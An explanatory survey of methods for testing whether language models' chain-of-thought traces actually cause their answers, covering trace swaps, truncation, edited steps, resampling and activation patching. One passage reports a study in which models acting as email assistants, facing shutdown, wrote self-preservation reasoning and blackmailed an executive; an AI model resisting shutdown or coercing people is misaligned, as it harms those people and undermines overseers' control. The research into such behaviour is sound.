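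The commenter also objected that the swap is unnatural. During the loan training, the nationality and the trace almost always favoured the same recommendation, so the reward did little to train the model on which to follow when they conflict. The 85% measures what the model happens to do in such a conflict, and is weak evidence about ordinary use, where the conflict hardly ever arises.

A mismatch between the prompt and the swapped trace can be hard to see in the text. If changing the prompt makes each token of a 300-token trace 2% less probable on average, no single word would look out of place, but the whole trace would be about 430 times less probable ($0.98^{300} \approx 0.0023$). Researchers can calculate this ratio for every swapped trace and check whether the answer departs from the trace only in unlikely combinations of prompt and trace. If it does, the mismatch itself may be responsible.

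Garcia had Qwen 2.5-3B write its own solutions, then gave those solutions wrong answer lines. The model followed the wrong answer 69% of the time, compared with 63% for solutions written in advance, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So unfamiliar wording doesn't explain why the model followed the wrong answer, but both versions were still unusual because the steps conflicted with the answer line.

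The loan researchers also used only traces that never mentioned nationality. This avoided open contradictions, such as a prompt about an American applicant followed by a trace about "the Canadian applicant", but it means the 85% describes only cases where the trace didn't mention nationality.

### Which traces enter the test

The swap result does not cover the roughly 44% of the loan model's responses that mentioned nationality. Other studies keep only the questions that the model answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) works out how much this filter changes a score.

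Let $C$ be 1 if the original answer is correct and 0 if it isn't. Let $A$ be 1 if the model responds appropriately to the experimenter's change. The average of $A$ over all questions is $E[A]$, and its average over correctly answered questions is $E[AC]/E[C]$. The gap between them is

$$\Delta = \frac{E[AC]}{E[C]} - E[A] = \frac{\text{Cov}(A, C)}{P(C=1)}$$

The covariance in the numerator is positive when correct answers and appropriate responses tend to occur together. The formula is an identity, so it holds whatever the reason for the association.

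Suppose half the questions are easy and half are hard. The model answers 90% of the easy ones correctly and responds appropriately to 80% of the changes. For the hard ones, the figures are 10% and 20%. If answering correctly and responding appropriately are unrelated within each group, the model responds appropriately on 50% of all questions but on 74% of those it answers correctly, because nearly all of its correct answers are to easy questions.

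Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic tasks in four models that made some mistakes, and it was positive in all four. For GLM-5.3, tested on 1,000 tasks, the score rose from 50.7% to 58.1%, a gap of 7.4 points (95% interval 4.3 to 10.4). The gap was 6.0 points for DeepSeek-v4-flash. The other two models had smaller gaps, with intervals that included zero. Differences in the number of operations accounted for 43% of the gap in GLM-5.3, and Pan and Pan do not explain the rest.

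These numbers don't transfer directly to swap tests. Pan and Pan changed a value in the task and presented the result as a new task, so to respond appropriately, the model had to solve the new version. A model that solved one version was unsurprisingly more likely to solve the other. In a trace swap, the gap could have the opposite sign. The model answers easy questions correctly more often, but it may also be more able to answer them without the trace, so keeping only correct answers could understate the trace's influence.

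The algebra also applies to other filters. If $C$ is 1 when the trace doesn't mention nationality, the algebra gives the difference between the loan experiment's figure and the figure for all traces. Pan and Pan recommend scoring every trace when the response is observable for all of them, as in a swap test, and otherwise stating which traces the score covers. When a filter serves a purpose, as in the loan experiment, researchers can report the excluded traces separately.

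### A second route to the same answer

An answer can survive a swap because the model has another way to reach it. Suppose a model approves a loan if either the nationality or the trace favours approval:

| | Favourable trace | Unfavourable trace |
|---|---|---|
| Canadian prompt | Approve | Approve |
| American prompt | Approve | Reject |

If a test starts with the Canadian prompt and the favourable trace, changing either one alone leaves the approval in place, which makes the other look fully responsible. A researcher has to change both to see that either one was enough.

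This rule can't explain most of the loan result. For an American applicant with an unfavourable trace, changing the prompt to Canadian would change the recommendation. If the model applied the rule to everyone, with equal numbers of Canadians and Americans, only half of the recommendations would stay the same. For 85% to stay the same, the rule could apply to at most 30% of applicants, even if the model always followed the trace for the others.

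Cox and colleagues give an example of a second route. For each model and task, they took 50 correct answers and replaced the reasoning with an ellipsis. In 18 of the 20 combinations of model and task, no more than 20% of the answers changed. They then altered the reasoning so that it supported the opposite answer. On the anachronisms task, this changed more than half of every model's answers.

The models could answer when an ellipsis replaced their reasoning, but they often followed misleading reasoning when they were given it. Cox and colleagues treat the ellipsis result as the direct test and conclude that the answer usually doesn't depend on the reasoning. That conclusion goes too far if it means that the models ignored their reasoning. The anachronism questions were among those where probes could predict the answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began, so a misleading trace can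 change even an answer that is available early.

Researchers can check whether a model has a second route to the answer by giving it the question without any reasoning. Garcia recommends running this control before interpreting the effect of any change to a trace. On the GSM8K problems, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 97% with a worked solution and 6% from the question alone, so it could rarely have reached the right answer without the solution. Qwen 2.5-32B scored 30% from the question alone, so it could have done so more often.

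The control doesn't exclude a second route within the trace itself, such as a repeated result.

### What each outcome supports

The conclusion depends on which text the researcher changed and on whether the answer changed with it.

| Change | Result | What it supports | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New prompt, same trace | Answer stays | The trace was enough to keep the answer despite the new prompt | Whether the steps mattered or only the stated conclusion, and whether the model had decided before writing |
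| New prompt, same trace | Answer changes to fit the prompt | The changed fact can affect the answer without changing the words of the trace | Whether the effect came directly from the prompt or through the activations at the trace tokens |
| Same prompt, new trace | Answer follows the trace | The words of the trace can outweigh the prompt | Whether the model needs a trace to answer |
| Same prompt, new trace | Answer stays | The model did not need the original words to reach this answer | Whether it used them in the original run |

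If the answer fits neither the prompt nor the trace, the combination may simply have confused the model.

The evidence on the loan model shows only that the finished trace usually outweighed a change of nationality in the prompt when the trace did not mention nationality and the model had to answer immediately. To show that the model reached its decision by reasoning, researchers would also need to establish which parts of the trace mattered and whether the decision was already present before the first of those parts.

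## Truncating, editing and resampling the reasoning

To find out which parts of a trace affect the answer, researchers make smaller changes than replacing the whole trace. They keep the prompt the same and cut the trace short, alter a single step, or have the model write the rest again from a chosen sentence.

### Early answering

The simplest of these tests stops the model partway through its reasoning and asks for the answer. Lanham, Chen and colleagues introduced this method, called early answering, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023). They gave a 175-billion-parameter assistant model eight sets of multiple-choice questions and collected 100 reasoning traces per question, most of them three to six sentences long. They cut each trace to zero sentences, one sentence, two sentences and so on, and asked for the answer each time. They measured how often this early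 answer matched the one the model gave after the complete trace.

The area over the curve summarises the results in a single number. The curve plots the share of matching answers against the share of the trace that the model received. If the early answers always match, the curve is flat at 100% and the area over it is zero. Suppose instead that 40% of answers match with no trace, 50% after a quarter of it, 60% after half and 80% after three quarters. Joining these points with straight lines, and ending at 100% for the full trace, gives an area of 0.35.

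| Questions | Early answering | Added mistakes | Accuracy gained by reasoning (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra problems) | 0.44 | 0.52 | 15.3 |
| LogiQA (logic) | 0.26 | 0.31 | 1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 0.12 | 0.21 | 3.8 |
| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 0.12 | 0.23 | −4.7 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 0.11 | 0.20 | 4.4 |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0.07 | 0.15 | 2.7 |
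| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.05 | 0.11 | 2.3 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.8 |

The reasoning changed the answer more than 60% of the time on AQuA and less than 10% of the time on each of the three sets of science questions. On ARC-Easy, the model was already right 96% of the time without reasoning, so there was little to change. More surprisingly, reasoning changed many answers on LogiQA but raised accuracy by only one percentage point. The model must have abandoned right answers almost as often as wrong ones, so a gain in accuracy is a poor measure of how much the reasoning influences the answer.

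Newer models write much longer traces. In *Probing the Trajectories of Reasoning Traces in Large Language Models*, Ballon, Verbeken and colleagues (2026) cut the traces of five Qwen3 and gpt-oss models at every tenth of their length. On the science questions in GPQA Diamond, accuracy rose from 31–42% without a trace to 49–73% with the whole trace, and it rose fastest over the last 40% of the trace. The answers to between 7% and 11% of the questions went from right to wrong.

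The format of the test can also distort its results. Qwen3-8B lost accuracy between 90% and 100% of the trace because of this format, and the last tenth of the reasoning had little to do with it. In 27% of its traces, the model had put its answer in the formatted box used for final results in mathematics, which made it more likely to give "A" when the researchers asked for a single letter.

### The commitment boundary

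Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, used truncation to find the sentence at which a model settles on its answer. Let $X_i$ be the prompt, the first $i$ sentences of the trace, the marker that closes the reasoning, and a phrase such as "Therefore, the final answer is". The step confidence $p_i$ is the probability of the model's preferred answer at that point, which they read from the answer's first token. The commitment boundary $i^*$ is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

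$$p_i = \max_a P(a \mid X_i), \qquad \Delta_i = p_i - p_{i-1}, \qquad i^* = \arg\max_{1 \le i \le n} \Delta_i$$

Suppose the confidence is 0.20 with no trace, then 0.30, 0.25, 0.80, 0.85 and 0.90 after each successive sentence of a five-sentence trace. The changes are 0.10, −0.05, 0.55, 0.05 and 0.05, so the boundary is sentence 3, where the rise is 5.5 times the next largest.

The preferred answer can change along the way, so high confidence alone does not mean that the model has reached its final answer. Scalena and colleagues therefore set a threshold halfway between the confidence with no trace and with the full trace:

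$$\tau = p_0 + \tfrac{1}{2}(p_n - p_0)$$

In the example, $\tau$ is 0.55. Below this threshold, the model counts as having no guess. Above it, the answer counts as a final guess if it matches the answer after the full trace and a mid-guess if it doesn't. Traces of gpt-oss-20b that contained a mid-guess were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer (688 tokens compared with 306). The mid-guesses tended to recur when the model attempted the same problem again.

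In 3,119 traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for the MATH-500 problems, the largest rise was a median of 4.6 times the second largest. The boundary came 43–68% of the way through gpt-oss-20b's traces, depending on the question set, but only 13–23% of the way through gemma-4-26B's. In every trace, confidence stayed above the threshold from the boundary to the end. Scalena and colleagues call the text after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning it accompanies the answer without affecting it. This text often contains doubts and checks that look like real deliberation.

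These figures describe only traces in which reasoning helped. Scalena and colleagues discarded every trace whose question the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and every trace that raised the model's confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. All the remaining traces therefore contained a substantial rise in confidence, though not necessarily in one sentence. The filter may also explain why they found that the model mattered more than question difficulty, while Goodfire's researchers found a strong effect of difficulty. Goodfire's easier questions included many that a model could answer from the start, which the filter would have removed.

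Scalena and colleagues corrupted numbers in gpt-oss-20b's reasoning traces for AIME 2025, a harder mathematics competition. They picked a percentage of the numbers at random and shifted each one up or down by 1 to 5.

| Numbers corrupted | Answers that survived, corruption before the boundary | Answers that survived, corruption after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Numbers before the boundary clearly matter more, but the comparison exaggerates the difference. When the researchers corrupted the part before the boundary, they also deleted everything after it, so the model had no intact later text to use. When they corrupted the later part, they left the earlier part in place, which was enough by itself to produce the answer. A fairer comparison would keep the rest of the trace in both cases.

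The table is also evidence against describing the later text as "epiphenomenal". Corrupting half the numbers after the boundary changed 28% of answers, even though the text before it was intact. The model could have stopped at the boundary and given the same answer, but when it continued, the later text could still change that answer. Scalena and colleagues warn against calling the later text useless. They also point out that asking for an immediate answer is an intervention, because it may make a model answer when it would otherwise have kept reasoning.

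### Adding mistakes

Truncation can't test whether the model uses the content of a particular step, because it also removes everything that follows. Lanham and colleagues therefore also inserted mistakes by having a second language model rewrite one sentence of the trace to make it wrong. The original model then continued from the altered sentence and gave its answer.

In one AQuA question, 30% of "Huhulians" own a television and 24% of those own at least four. The original trace multiplied the two figures and got 7.2%, which was one of the options. The altered sentence changed 24% to 20%. The model then calculated 6%, which was not an option, and chose 4.67%. The researchers describe this as choosing the closest option, although 7.2% is slightly closer to 6%.

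The question sets ranked in almost the same order with added mistakes as with early answering. The scores are hard to interpret on their own. At least 80% of the rewritten sentences contained a plausible mistake, so up to 20% may have given the model no reason to change its answer. When the answer did change, there was often no way to say what it should have changed to, as the Huhulian question shows, so the change could have come from following the altered step or from general confusion.

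### Edits with a known consequence

*Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this ambiguity by using tasks in which a fixed rule turns the intermediate reasoning into the answer. In one task, the model reads a short computer program and lists the value of each variable before it states the result. One program sets $y$ to its input plus 1, then doubles $y$ to get the result. For an input of 3, the model correctly wrote that $y$ is 4 and that the result is 8. If the researchers change the 4 to a 7, a model that follows its trace should answer 14. An answer of 8 means the edit had no effect, and any other number suggests confusion.

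In another task, the model grades a chemistry answer by marking each item of a checklist true or false and counting the true ones. In one case, Qwen-3 8B marked seven items true and gave a grade of 7. When the researchers changed one of these to false, the model gave a 6.

Let $m_i$ be the model's own intermediate reasoning for question $i$, $y_i$ its answer, and $f$ the rule that connects them. Stars mark the edited reasoning and the answer that follows it. Somov and colleagues calculate two scores:

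$$F_{\text{ID}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(m_i) = y_i\big]$$

$$F_{\text{Strong}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\big[f(m_i) = y_i \text{ and } f(m_i^{*}) = y_i^{*}\big]$$

$F_{\text{ID}}$ is the share of answers that fit the model's own reasoning. $F_{\text{Strong}}$ is the share of questions where the answer fits the reasoning both before and after the edit. Across 12 models, the average gap between the two scores was around 20 percentage points on three of the four tasks and about 7 on the fourth, which used tables of data. The next table gives separate shares for answers that fit the reasoning before the edit and after it.

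| Model | Grading, before | Grading, after | Code, before | Code, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-3 8B | 63% | 71% | 55% | 35% |
| Qwen-3 32B | 85% | 86% | 66% | 27% |
| Qwen-3 235B | 83% | 83% | 74% | 17% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 70% | 77% | 60% | 47% |

When the large Qwen models followed their own checklist, they almost always followed an edited one too, but they mostly ignored edited values in code. A grade depends on adding up the checklist, whereas a capable model can work out what a short program does by reading it. Of the 12 models, Qwen-3 235B had the most consistent code traces before the edits but depended on them least. Agreement between a trace and its answer is therefore weak evidence that the answer came from the trace.

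It would be harsh to call this a failure, because the program does return 8 and the standard prompt didn't include a warning that somebody might have changed the model's trace. When Somov and colleagues added that warning and told Qwen-3 8B to trust the edited reasoning over everything else, its $F_{\text{Strong}}$ rose from 0.52 to 0.63 on grading, stayed at 0.30 on code and fell from 0.31 to 0.21 on fact-checking.

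They also let models pass the intermediate reasoning to an external tool that applied the rule. The gap between the two scores then fell below 3 points in most cases, which they attribute partly to the difficulty of applying the rule unaided. But copying values into a tool is an easier task. A model that copies the edited values has read them, but it might still ignore them when it produces the answer itself.

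Models followed edits that introduced errors into correct reasoning more often than edits that corrected faulty reasoning. However, corrections were possible only on questions where the model had reasoned incorrectly, and those questions were probably harder.

### Steps that back each other up

An edit can also have no effect because another step contains the same information. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, deal with this by testing each step twice. They change the numbers in a step slightly, ask for an immediate answer, and record how far the probability of the model's original answer falls. They then repeat the comparison after changing the numbers in all the preceding steps as well. If $d_1$ is the difference that the step makes when the earlier steps are intact and $d_0$ is the difference when they are corrupted, the true-thinking score is

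$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(|d_1| + |d_0|\big)$$

Suppose a step checks a result that the model has already stated. With the earlier steps intact, altering the check lowers the probability of the answer only from 0.95 to 0.94. With the earlier steps corrupted, altering the check lowers it from 0.70 to 0.10. The score is the average of the two drops, (0.01 + 0.60)/2, or about 0.31. Testing only with the earlier steps intact would have made the check look irrelevant.

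Even with this allowance, many steps had almost no effect. Zhao and colleagues call a step decorative if its score is 0.005 or less, so neither alteration moved the probability by more than one percentage point. On the MATH problems, nearly 60% of the steps were decorative in Qwen3.6-35B, about 35% in Kimi-K2.6 and nearly 30% in Nemotron3-Super-120B. Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some checked earlier work.

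To test the scores, they deleted steps from Nemotron3-Super-120B's traces. Accuracy mostly held when they removed the lowest-scoring half but fell quickly when they removed high-scoring steps. Deleting many steps at once is a useful check because it would reveal steps that look unimportant individually only because others in the group can replace them. The result is less impressive if the remaining half usually states the answer. Later steps did tend to score higher, and Garcia's experiments showed that some models readily copy an answer stated near the end.

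### Resampling from a sentence

Both truncation and editing can leave the model with text that it would not have written. In resampling, the model writes the alternative itself. Bogdan and colleagues chose ten difficult mathematics problems and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each from R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. These are the 20 traces on which they also measured attention. To measure the importance of a sentence $S$, they follow four steps:

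1. Keep the trace up to and including $S$, have the model continue 100 times, and record the final answers.
2. Cut the trace just before $S$ and have the model continue 100 times, so that each run has a new sentence $T$ in its place.
3. Discard the runs in which $T$ means much the same as $S$, according to a separate model that scores the similarity of sentences.
4. Compare the two sets of answers using the KL divergence.

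$$\text{Importance}(S) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T \not\approx S) \parallel p(A)\,\big]$$

Here $A$ is the answer when $S$ is present and $A'$ is the answer when the model has replaced it.

The third step matters because a model often writes the same thing again. Suppose 80% of runs with $S$ reach the right answer, compared with 30% of those in which the model writes something different. If there is only one wrong answer, the importance is 0.58 nats. If 60 of the 100 replacements merely reword $S$ and the researcher leaves them in, accuracy without $S$ appears to be 60%, and the importance drops to 0.10. However, the estimate becomes unreliable if fewer than about ten replacements remain after filtering.

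Bogdan and colleagues sorted the sentences by function. Sentences that made plans or expressed doubt, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, scored highest for importance. Sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations scored lower. The pattern was similar in R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

### Where truncation and resampling disagree

When Bogdan and colleagues instead forced an immediate answer after each sentence, calculations ranked as the most important kind of sentence. An invented example shows how the two methods can rank the same sentences differently. It uses the problem about the binary digits of 66666 from the attention-suppression case study. The correct answer is 19.

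| Point in the trace | Correct if forced to answer | Correct if allowed to continue |
|---|---|---|
| Before the plan | 5% | 40% |
| After the plan to convert the number to decimal | 5% | 90% |
| After the calculation that gives 19 | 95% | 95% |

Measured by forced answers, the plan gets no credit, because the model can't state a result it hasn't calculated, and the calculation gets 90 points. Measured by resampling, the plan gets 50 points, because it puts the model on the right path, and the calculation gets only 5, because the model would nearly always have done it anyway once it had the plan.

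The real trace behaved much like this. Accuracy under resampling fell from sentence 6 to sentence 12, while the model was heading for the wrong answer of 20. It then jumped at sentence 13, where the model turned to the decimal conversion, but forced answers did not show this jump.

Resampling can therefore give almost no importance to a sentence that the answer depends on. Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job candidates. When the model wrote "Therefore, the answer is no", it rejected the candidate 99% of the time, but the sentence had very little effect under resampling. Resampling measures whether the outcome was still open when the model wrote the sentence, and here the earlier reasoning had already settled it. If the sentence were removed, the model would write an equivalent one. An edit instead measures whether the model reads the sentence when it answers.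 Changing "no" to "yes" might well have changed the decision, as Garcia's edited answer lines did.

Removed content can also return later in the trace. Macar and colleagues measured this in a scenario where a model working as an email assistant learns that an executive plans to shut it down, and that the same executive is having an affair. They took traces that ended in blackmail, removed a sentence, and resampled again whenever the same idea reappeared. The number of rounds that it takes to keep an idea out is its resilience. They then calculated importance using only runs in which the idea never returned:

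$$\text{Importance}^{++}(S_i) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\,p(A' \mid T_j \not\approx S_i \text{ for all } j \ge i) \parallel p(A)\,\big]$$

Sentences about self-preservation, such as "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations", disappeared after one to four rounds in all four models and had an importance of only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail scored much higher. Macar and colleagues infer that the models were not acting on the stated wish to survive, though they stress that the result isn't conclusive.

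The finding about plans partly results from how the measure works. A run in which the model never mentions threatening the executive is unlikely to end in blackmail, whatever led the model to take another course. Because the measure selects runs by what comes later, a sentence's score can include differences that arose elsewhere. The low score for self-preservation is more convincing, because the same selection would tend to raise that score.

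### AttriCoT

Resampling takes a lot of compute. The traces in *Thought Anchors* averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sampling 100 continuations from every sentence of an average trace would produce 14,400 continuations, or roughly 30 million tokens if each is about as long as the text it replaces.

*Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026), presented at a workshop of the machine-learning conference ICML, describes AttriCoT, a method that needs much less computation and generates no new text. The researchers delete one sentence of the prompt or trace at a time, run the model once on the remaining text, and record the new probability of each later sentence. A prompt of 6 sentences and a trace of 144 need 150 such runs, plus one for the original text.

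For each later sentence $t$, the method averages the log probabilities of its tokens to get a score $s_t$. It then fits a linear model, in which $I_k$ is 1 if earlier sentence $k$ is present and 0 if it is missing:

$$s_t \approx \gamma_t + \sum_{k<t} \beta_{k,t}\, I_k$$

The coefficient $\beta_{k,t}$ is the importance of sentence $k$ for sentence $t$. When every run deletes a single sentence and the fit has no extra penalty, the coefficient is the fall in sentence $t$'s score when sentence $k$ is deleted. If sentence 20 has an average log probability of −0.3 in the full text and −0.9 without sentence 5, the importance of sentence 5 for sentence 20 is 0.6.

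Wei and colleagues checked AttriCoT's rankings by deleting together the sentences ranked most important, up to a fifth of the earlier text, and measuring how much less probable a later sentence became. On school mathematics problems with a distilled Llama-8B model, AttriCoT scored highest, at 231, compared with 196 for the attention suppression of Bogdan and colleagues and 136 for the best ranking from a language model that simply read the trace. AttriCoT also came first in almost every other combination of four models and five question sets. The test favours AttriCoT, though, because it also produces its rankings by deleting text and measuring log probability. Wei and colleagues did not compare AttriCoT with resampling.

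Like attention suppression, the method can miss a sentence's influence when another sentence repeats its content. Wei and colleagues also tried deleting random pairs of sentences, which raised the score only from 231 to 232. Their linear model adds up separate contributions, so it can't represent an effect that appears only when two sentences are both missing. Log probability may also fall because of wording. For example, a sentence that begins "So that gives" becomes less likely once the preceding line is gone, even if the model would reach the same answer.

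AttriCoT is most useful for quickly mapping a whole trace. In several models, the prompt mattered most to the first sentences of the trace, less to those that followed, and more again from about halfway to four fifths of the way through. Wei and colleagues suggest that models return to the question at that stage to check a result, but they have not tested this.

### When the model repairs the edit

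A model may correct an altered step, as GPT-4 often did in Paul and colleagues' experiments. The step then appears not to affect the answer, even though the model took it into account. Lanham and colleagues' experiment also allowed such corrections, because the model itself wrote the reasoning that followed the altered step.

*Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports such repairs in every model tested, from 7 to 671 billion parameters, including models without special training in reasoning. All except DeepSeek-R1 still lost meaningful accuracy. According to *Lost at the Beginning of Reasoning* (2025), a wrong first step lowered most models' accuracy by 3.7% to 11.4% but had no effect on Qwen3-235B-A22B.

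Models sometimes correct an error in their reasoning only in the final answer, leaving no sign of the correction in the trace. Phan, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models*, inserted arithmetic errors such as 3 + 4 = 6 into the reasoning and let the models continue. In one case, the error led to a conclusion of $20 in the trace, but the model then gave the correct answer of $18. On school mathematics problems, three distilled R1 models corrected the error only in the answer in 55% to 78% of cases and in the trace in fewer than 6%. Qwen3-4B corrected 43% of errors in the trace and another 20% only in the answer.

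Phan and colleagues conclude that the models detect the error in a faulty trace internally. A simpler possibility is that the models ignore the trace and solve the problem again when they write the answer. To test this, the researchers hid the question, and the models still gave some correct answers after faulty traces. This makes it less likely that the models worked only from the question, but a trace often repeats the question's figures, so a model could still solve the problem again from those.

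Tests with inserted errors may also overstate how well models repair their own errors. In ordinary runs, the 8-billion-parameter R1 model reached a right answer after a wrong trace on 1.9% of the school mathematics problems, which is about 11% of the traces that went wrong. The likely reason is that experimenters insert errors mostly into problems the model can solve, whereas its own errors occur on problems that are hard for it.

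A model that must answer immediately cannot correct earlier mistakes in writing, and this can greatly lower its accuracy. Ballon and colleagues gave models the first part of a reasoning trace that was heading for a wrong answer, written by another, usually weaker, model. Given a fifth of the trace, the models answered 21–34% of the GPQA questions correctly if they had to answer at once, and 43–68% if they could continue reasoning. Given four fifths, they answered 16–25% and 26–50% correctly. Models recover more easily from an early mistake than from a late one, at least when they can continue reasoning.

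The effect of an edit also depends on where the new text comes from. Macar and colleagues tried to discourage blackmail by inserting sentences that expressed doubt or raised ethical concerns. Sentences that they wrote by hand or took from other traces had effects close to zero, and the models often ignored or quickly overrode them. When they instead sampled sentences with the same meaning from the model at that point in the trace, blackmail fell much more, in some cases to zero. Experiments with handwritten edits may therefore understate how much a model's own reasoning influences it.

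Researchers can account for explicit corrections by reading what the model writes after the edit. Suppose they alter a step in 100 traces and 40 answers change to fit the alteration. If the model explicitly corrects the step in 45 of the other 60 traces, it evidently read the step in at least 85, although counting only changed answers would give 40. In the remaining 15, the model may have corrected the step without saying so, or the step may have played no part, and researchers can't tell which from the text alone.

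## Replacing the activations at reasoning tokens

Researchers often can't tell from the text alone whether a model used a step, so they also look inside the model. In activation patching, they keep the words of the trace the same and replace the activations the model computed at those words.

### How activation patching works

The method needs two runs that lead to different answers and a third that mixes them:

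1. Run the model on a prompt and its trace, and save the activations. This is the clean run.
2. Run it again with one fact changed, so that the answer changes too. This is the corrupted run.
3. Repeat the corrupted run, but overwrite the activations at one chosen token and layer with those from the clean run. The model computes everything after that point from the replacement.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the clean answer.

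Researchers repeat the last two steps for many tokens and layers to map where changing the activations changes the answer. They can also patch in the other direction, from the corrupted run into the clean one.

The usual measure starts from the logits, the raw scores that the softmax turns into probabilities for the next token. Let $A$ be the clean answer and $B$ the corrupted one. The logit difference and its normalised form are

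$$\text{LD} = \text{logit}(A) - \text{logit}(B), \qquad \text{NLD} = \frac{\text{LD}_{\text{patched}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}{\text{LD}_{\text{clean}} - \text{LD}_{\text{corrupted}}}$$

A normalised logit difference of 0 means that the patch changed nothing, and 1 means that it fully restored the clean result. Suppose the logit difference is 3 in the clean run, −3 in the corrupted run and 0 after the patch. The normalised value is then 0.5, and the two answers are equally likely. The value at which the model switches to the clean answer depends on the clean and corrupted differences. If they are 5 and −1, the model switches at about 0.17.

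A patch to the output of layer 10 affects only the layers above it. Later tokens can still read the old information from the patched token's keys and values in layers 1 to 10. If the information that affects the answer has already moved to later tokens in those layers, the patch has no effect, even though the answer depends on the patched token.

### From the reasoning token to the answer token

Zhang and colleagues patched the three distilled R1 models whose attention they had measured. They used pairs of questions, such as whether a pentagon has 5 or 6 sides and whether a hexagon has 5 or 6 sides. OpenAI's o1 model wrote 200 pairs. They discarded pairs with answers longer than one token or with very long traces, and kept 67 pairs for R1-Qwen-7B, 59 for R1-Llama-8B and only 22 for R1-Qwen-1.5B, whose traces were often too long.

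Patching requires matching token positions, but a model writes reasoning traces of different lengths for a pentagon and a hexagon. Zhang and colleagues therefore replaced the end of each trace and each answer with a standard phrase, padded the texts to equal length, and then patched the tokens of the phrase that closes the trace.

In the pentagon example, patching the single token that states the result raised the normalised logit difference to up to about 0.5. That is a large effect for one token, since the question and the rest of the trace were still about the hexagon.

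The effect of patching the reasoning tokens faded in the middle layers. Around the same depth, patching the last tokens before the answer began to work instead. The result had apparently already been transferred from the trace to these later tokens, so changing it in the trace had little effect. The same shift appeared across the other question pairs, in roughly the layers where Zhang and colleagues had found heads that attend strongly to the trace.

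The patched token was the trace's stated conclusion, so the experiment mainly shows that a model can copy a result from its trace. The effect was stronger when the closing phrase put the result in the same kind of box as the final answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may help with this copying. These attention heads find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. It remains unclear whether the steps before the conclusion mattered.

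### Activations that could produce an answer

Mehrafarin and colleagues moved activations from a run with reasoning into a run without it. They told a model to answer a GSM8K problem directly, then replaced the hidden state at the last token of the prompt with one from a reasoning trace for the same problem. At least one such patch led to the right answer for 99.5% of problems in Llama 3.1 8B and 99.7% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Without a patch, Llama solved 8.7% of problems and Qwen solved 19.8%.

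These figures count the best of many attempts. The researchers tried every token of the trace at about half of the layers, or about 2,400 patches for a 150-token trace in a 32-layer model. Depending on the model and layer, 18% to 35% of individual patches worked. When the researchers replaced the successful hidden states with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the patches still worked.

Patches succeeded more often when they came from positions less likely to contain a finished result. In Llama, hidden states at verbs succeeded 42% of the time, compared with 13% for those at numbers within a calculation. Patches from the first quarter of the trace succeeded more often than those from the last. Patches from ordinary words often made the model write out its working, whereas patches from mathematical tokens tended to produce a short, usually wrong answer. Many successful patches may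 therefore have prompted the model to reason from scratch, without carrying over a solution.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) ran Qwen2.5-0.5B on simple word problems with and without reasoning. They copied the outputs of attention heads from the run with reasoning into the run without it, just after the words "The answer is". Patching single heads had little effect, but patching a set of heads together moved the output towards that of the reasoning run. Random activations did not. Activations from a different problem had a weaker but still meaningful effect. Since those can't have contained the answer to the current problem, part of what transfers must be more general than that answer.

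Both studies show how activations from a reasoning trace can affect a run without one. To find out whether a model uses a step in its own reasoning, researchers have to patch the activations at that step within the trace itself.

### A predicted answer for every patch

Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, replaced activations at reasoning tokens in lookup tasks where each patch should produce a specific new answer. The prompt lists facts about invented names, plus some irrelevant facts. The model must follow a chain of 2 to 6 facts, write down the name it reaches at each step, and then give the answer.

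In an invented example, the prompt states that Blick's friend is Dorn, Dorn's teacher is Zam and Wex's teacher is Prill. Asked for the teacher of Blick's friend, the model writes "Step 1: Dorn", then "Step 2: Zam", and answers Zam. In a second prompt, Blick's friend is Wex, so the model writes "Step 1: Wex". The researchers save the activations at "Wex" and replace the activations at "Dorn" in the first run with them. The text still contains the word "Dorn", and the model generates everything after it. If the model uses the activations at step 1, it should now answer Prill.

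Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane call a step causally load-bearing if the patch produces the predicted answer. A change to any other answer doesn't count, because the patch might only have disrupted the model generally.

They made 50 tasks of each length and kept the runs in which the model originally answered correctly in the required format. That left 224 of the 250 runs for Qwen3-4B. The main results come from layer 8 of the model's 36 layers.

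| Change to Qwen3-4B's run | Gave the predicted answer |
|---|---|
| Patch the stated step | 76.9% |
| Patch the same activations into a random position | 11.3% |
| Patch the underlying fact in the prompt | 83% |
| Patch after the model has answered | 0% |
| Edit the name in the text | 88.2% |

The random-position control shows that inserting the new name's activations just anywhere in the text isn't enough to change the answer. In another control, the researchers inserted a name from an unrelated task, and the model gave that name as its answer in only 1% to 15% of cases. Patching the fact in the prompt was meant to show the largest effect patching could have. Patching the stated steps had about 93% of that effect, slightly less than the 96% that Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane give.

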